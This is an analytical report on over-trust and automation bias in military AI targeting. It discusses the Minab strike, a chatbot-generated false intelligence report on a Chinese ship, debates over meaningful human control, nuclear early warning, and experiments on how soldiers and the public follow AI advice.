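In earlier reporting, officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited sources who blamed people. But over-trust is itself a human error, so blaming people does not rule it out. No public evidence shows that an algorithm chose the school, and it is unclear how much difference a more sceptical use of Maven would have made.

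Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such mistakes. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Such a tool could well catch the next out-of-date record. But staff would also have more reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike, so Central Command will need to know how many bad records the tool misses.

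### The Chinese ship

The other Iran war case is a clearer example of someone believing an AI system. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

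Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

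The analyst made an error of commission by passing on a wrong answer. The officers who planned the boarding apparently did not know that a chatbot had produced the finding, so their mistake was instead to trust the report's format and the institution behind it. Training them to be wary of AI would not have helped unless the report had disclosed that AI was used. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the manifest itself was wrong, which sets the case apart from Minab. The accounts also leave open whether any rule required the analyst to check or label the chatbot's answer.

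The case rests on four anonymous sources. A check did eventually work, but very late, and one source said the report "almost started a war".

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and the Red Cross want international law to guard against such failures. The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It later said that such control would require predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user about the system and the setting, a real chance to intervene in time, and someone who answers for the result. Under this standard, an officer who approves a target without understanding why the software picked it does not have meaningful control.

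The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed more specific rules in 2021. The rules would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the targets, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which they could be used, in particular by keeping the weapons away from civilians.

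Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, backed further consultations by 166 to 3, with Russia among the opponents. The convention's expert group had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026.

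Most of these proposals cover only autonomous weapons. Like the American directive, they could therefore leave out advisory software such as Lavender and Maven, which prompted the most recent complaints of over-trust.

Some scholars doubt that human approval is a meaningful check even where the rules require it. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued that decades of automation had left operators with too little understanding of the systems, too little awareness of the situation and too little time. In their view, states had come to accept this reduced role as normal without debating it. The Patriot crew's single minute fits their description. Air defence is an extreme case, though, because missiles arrive so fast. Staff who plan strikes on fixed buildings often have days, and when they get only seconds, it is usually because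 a commander wants more targets.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, thinks more time would solve only part of the problem. She argues that people who work inside a fast targeting system come to see its targets as items to process, which weakens the moral restraint that human control is supposed to provide.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a related argument about moral deskilling, in which people lose moral judgment because machines make the decisions that used to exercise it. For Vallor, soldiers learn to judge when to hold fire by repeatedly making that decision and living with the results. If software makes most of these decisions, soldiers will have had little practice when they face a hard case. In a parallel case from aviation, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected in 2009 after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. The pilots stalled the aircraft and did not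 recognise what was happening, and all 228 people aboard died. Kahn and colleagues report concern that reliance on automation had eroded pilots' skills.

Vallor's argument remains a plausible prediction, because a decline in an officer's moral judgment is much harder to measure than a pilot's ability to recover from a stall. Vallor also allows that technology could improve moral skills if it were designed to. If Vallor's prediction is right, over-trust gets worse over time, because people who have lost the skill to question a recommendation have to rely on it more.

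### Nuclear early warning

Over-trust could do the most harm in nuclear warning. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later found that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile exhaust.

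Petrov had good reasons for his doubt, which makes the case an example of calibrated trust. He knew that the system was new, and he compared its report with other evidence and with what he knew of American strategy. He may not have prevented a war, since more senior officers would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. But a duty officer who passed the warning on would have left them less time to find the error.

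In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued that states that fear losing their nuclear forces in a surprise attack are the most tempted to automate such decisions despite the danger. A government confident that its submarines would survive has time to check a warning, but one that expects to lose all its forces within minutes may accept a higher risk of error in return for a faster or more certain response. By this argument, fear of an enemy can lead a government to adopt dangerous automation even if it doesn't greatly trust its machines.

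In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment covers the final order, but it would not stop a leader from giving the order in response to a false warning, the danger Petrov faced.

### How the worry changed

When the Pentagon began its main AI programmes in the late 2010s, much of the concern was that troops would reject the tools. By 2026, after Maven's use in the Iran war, critics were asking whether anyone had time to check the targets.

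Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, also put more stress on over-trust in 2026. He had run Project Maven from its start in 2017 and then led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where much of the job was persuading a cautious department to adopt AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon was in a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models. Shanahan called those limits reasonable and said that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were not ready for fully autonomous weapons.

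One retired general's view doesn't establish a trend, and Hegseth had pushed the other way in his memorandum the month before. But critics can now cite the Iran war against the claim that "speed wins". By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the conflict was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". That error is different from believing a bad recommendation, because a campaign can fail even if every target on its list is correct.

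## What experiments and surveys show

Accidents are a poor guide to how often people misjudge a machine, because investigators mostly study cases that ended badly. In an experiment, researchers can control when the machine's advice is right and count how often people follow it. Experiments on military tasks have found more reluctance to follow AI than critics of over-trust would expect, but some did not measure whether that reluctance was a mistake.

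### The automation-bias curve

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice attempts with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with parts of the image hidden. After most answers, they saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They also read that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

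Horowitz and Kahn expected people's reliance on AI to rise and then fall as they learn more about it. People who know nothing about AI tend to avoid it, people who know a little think they understand it better than they do, and people who know a lot recognise its limits. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence. To test this hypothesis, the researchers scored each participant's AI background using quiz questions, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI products.

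The results roughly followed the predicted pattern. Participants with the least AI background had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. That chance rose to a peak of 25% among those with more background, then fell to 16% at the highest level. For familiarity alone, it rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

However, the switching rate measures how often participants deferred to the AI, not whether they were right to. It counts a participant who gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one the same as one who gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. This makes the experts' results hard to interpret. According to the theory, the least informed people are the most averse to AI, and experts rely on it about as much as they should. Yet the experts switched even less than the least informed did, and the switching rate can't show whether they were better at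 judging the AI's answers or just more stubborn.

Another of Horowitz and Kahn's analyses, limited to people who had done badly in practice, suggests that those with more AI background were better at judging when to switch answers. The share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Lee and See would call this better resolution. But few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly, so the estimates for experts are based on few people.

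How often people switched also varied with their skill at the task. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The perfect scorers also paid more attention to the note about testing, switching about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing.

The note had more influence on participants with above-average trust in AI, who were much more likely to follow a well-tested algorithm than an untested one. This is awkward for the Pentagon's idea of justified confidence, because a good test record may have the least effect on sceptics, the people who most need persuading.

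### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's answer against a guide.

| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
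|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Coded as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |

The cadets did clearly better on over-trust. The first pair of percentages understates how often people followed wrong advice, because it includes rounds in which the advice was right. The modelled rates cover only rounds with wrong advice and are about twice as high. The gap between the groups is similar on both measures.

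The finding on under-trust is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of rounds is too large for that. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. The expected number of easier rounds with AI advice is therefore 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 for the cadets and 1,560 for the public, close to the 516 and 1,592 in the table. Since the AI was right at random about half the time, it would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those rounds.

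The count of rejected advice therefore seems to include cases where people gave the right answer, saw that the AI agreed, and kept it. Someone who never changed an answer would score about 50% on this measure, regardless of how good their judgment was.

By a rough calculation, the cadets would have received correct advice in about 258 rounds. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in the practice rounds, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of those, so only about 30 of the 229 supposed rejections would be real. The number of real rejections is probably higher, because the later rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds did not. But the published counts do not show that aversion was far more common than automation bias, or that cadets were as averse as the public.

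Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The study did not randomly assign people to receive the training, and the groups differed in other ways. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample, and the cadets took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI much more familiar. Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the difference, since AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for other factors.

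Attention might be the explanation. The public's 52% accuracy during practice is about what guessing between two answers would produce. Some respondents may not have understood the task or may not have been trying, and people with no real answer of their own have little reason to reject a wrong one.

The cadets also responded to the note about testing. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public switched about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the note did not predict accuracy. Both kinds of adviser were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing on a two-way question. The experiment shows that cadets respond to a claim of reliability, but not that their trust would follow a system's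 actual performance.

The experiment also did not test errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after seeing a recommendation. Some Central Command staff reportedly made such an error before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to flag bad intelligence.

Surveys of trust in AI can miss differences in behavior. The cadets and the public had almost the same average score on a trust questionnaire, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often. The cadets were both more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers, which a single score does not show.

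### The Israeli targeting experiments

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, comes closer to real military work. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the system or human analysts.

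*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than when it came from AI. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause high collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

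This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that military staff will approve whatever a machine recommends. But preferring human sources is not under-trust if those sources are more accurate, and it does not rule out over-trust. Suppose officers approved 70% of unsound strikes when a person recommended them and 60% when an AI did. They would be averse to the AI by this measure but would still approve most of its bad recommendations.

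Factors unrelated to the quality of the intelligence also influenced the participants. A reader who summarised the study's tables in a comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) wrote that approval was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy. If so, whether a recommendation was approved could depend on who reviewed it.

Survey answers may also be a limited guide to decisions in wartime. Participants judged invented strikes, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting for more targets. They also hadn't spent weeks working with a system that was usually right, which might have made them complacent. Real decisions may also be more hurried, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong.

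Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment offers a little evidence about pressure. In the harder rounds, people became about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice and 4.1 points more likely after human advice. Difficulty made people rely more on both AI and human advisers, with no sign of a larger effect for AI. But the harder rounds combined several kinds of difficulty, so the result does not isolate the effect of having less time.

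Shereshevsky cautions that the Israeli findings come from a single study with clear limitations, and is more worried about the scale of targeting than about automation bias. In one example, a traditional process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. AI could remove that limit even if staff judged every recommendation correctly. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument, and it is unclear whether armies without such software would cause much less destruction.

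Fast targeting may also leave officers no time for the caution that the Israeli participants showed. Critics told a Washington hearing in September 2026 that AI may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). An officer who distrusts the software but has no time to check it can only accept the recommendation or let the target go.

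### What American officers say they trust

Senior officers decide which systems their forces adopt, so their attitudes matter even if they never use the software themselves. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI that advises on decisions such as whether to go to war. The survey used a conjoint design, in which people judge invented systems whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature affects trust. Lushenko varied nine attributes in related work on battlefield AI, described in an article for Brookings.

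In the war-college survey, officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise and left people some control. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. International oversight increased their trust, and officers who thought Congress should approve military AI trusted it more. These answers suggest that some rules may make officers more willing to adopt AI, whereas Hegseth's memorandum treats many rules as obstacles to adoption.

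The survey is better evidence of what reassures officers than of whether they trust AI the right amount. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to work reliably. International oversight could make a system more reliable, but an officer who trusts it because someone oversees it still needs to know how often it is wrong.

Lushenko has also found that officers may approve of AI systems they do not trust. One possible reason is pressure from above, as Lushenko notes that military leaders' norms shape how their subordinates adopt technology. People may therefore use AI partly because others expect them to, and approval and usage figures could be much higher than actual trust.

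### Soldiers who ignored the AI

In simulations for a study published by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI had no detectable effect, good or bad, on people's decisions. The researchers thought participants disregarded the AI's information because they were confident in what they could see for themselves. They warned against concluding that AI would have no effect in real combat, and called for research on when people give weight to information from AI.

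Their explanation fits Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people who did better in practice were harder to sway. It also suggests that results from one military job may not apply to another. A soldier looking at a street can check the AI's output against what they see. An officer approving a strike from a distant headquarters may have only the software's display to go on, and has less reason to feel confident in disagreeing.

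### Whether training and explanations help

Lushenko cites research finding that a person and a machine working together can do worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Training and explanations are useful if they help people decide when to defer to the machine.

None of these studies compared soldiers who were assigned training with soldiers who were assigned none, so the evidence that training works is indirect. The automation-bias curve suggests that a brief introduction to AI could backfire by making people familiar with it before they understand its limits. This is only a possibility, because the curve comes from comparing different people at one moment, not from following the same people as they learn. Practice at the underlying task may be more useful than general lessons about AI, since someone who can identify an aircraft unaided has a basis for judging the machine's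 answer.

Later evidence on explanations is mixed, as were the results of DARPA's Explainable AI programme. In the Israeli experiments, extra information reduced aversion and, according to the abstract that Schneier reproduces, led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that overly simple or demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best got users to check the output independently.

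These findings can be consistent. Suppose an explanation raises officers' approval of sound recommendations from 70% to 80%, and of unsound ones from 30% to 40%. It has reduced aversion and increased over-trust by the same amount. An explanation that gives officers something to check, such as the date of a satellite image, is more likely to raise approval of only the sound recommendations.

Chatbots make this problem more pressing because they can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Researchers at the Wharton business school found in January 2026 that people who use large language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results, according to Defense One (2026). The aircraft experiments tested only a one-line recommendation, so they may understate how persuasive a chatbot would be to an analyst like the one who misread the Chinese ship's cargo.
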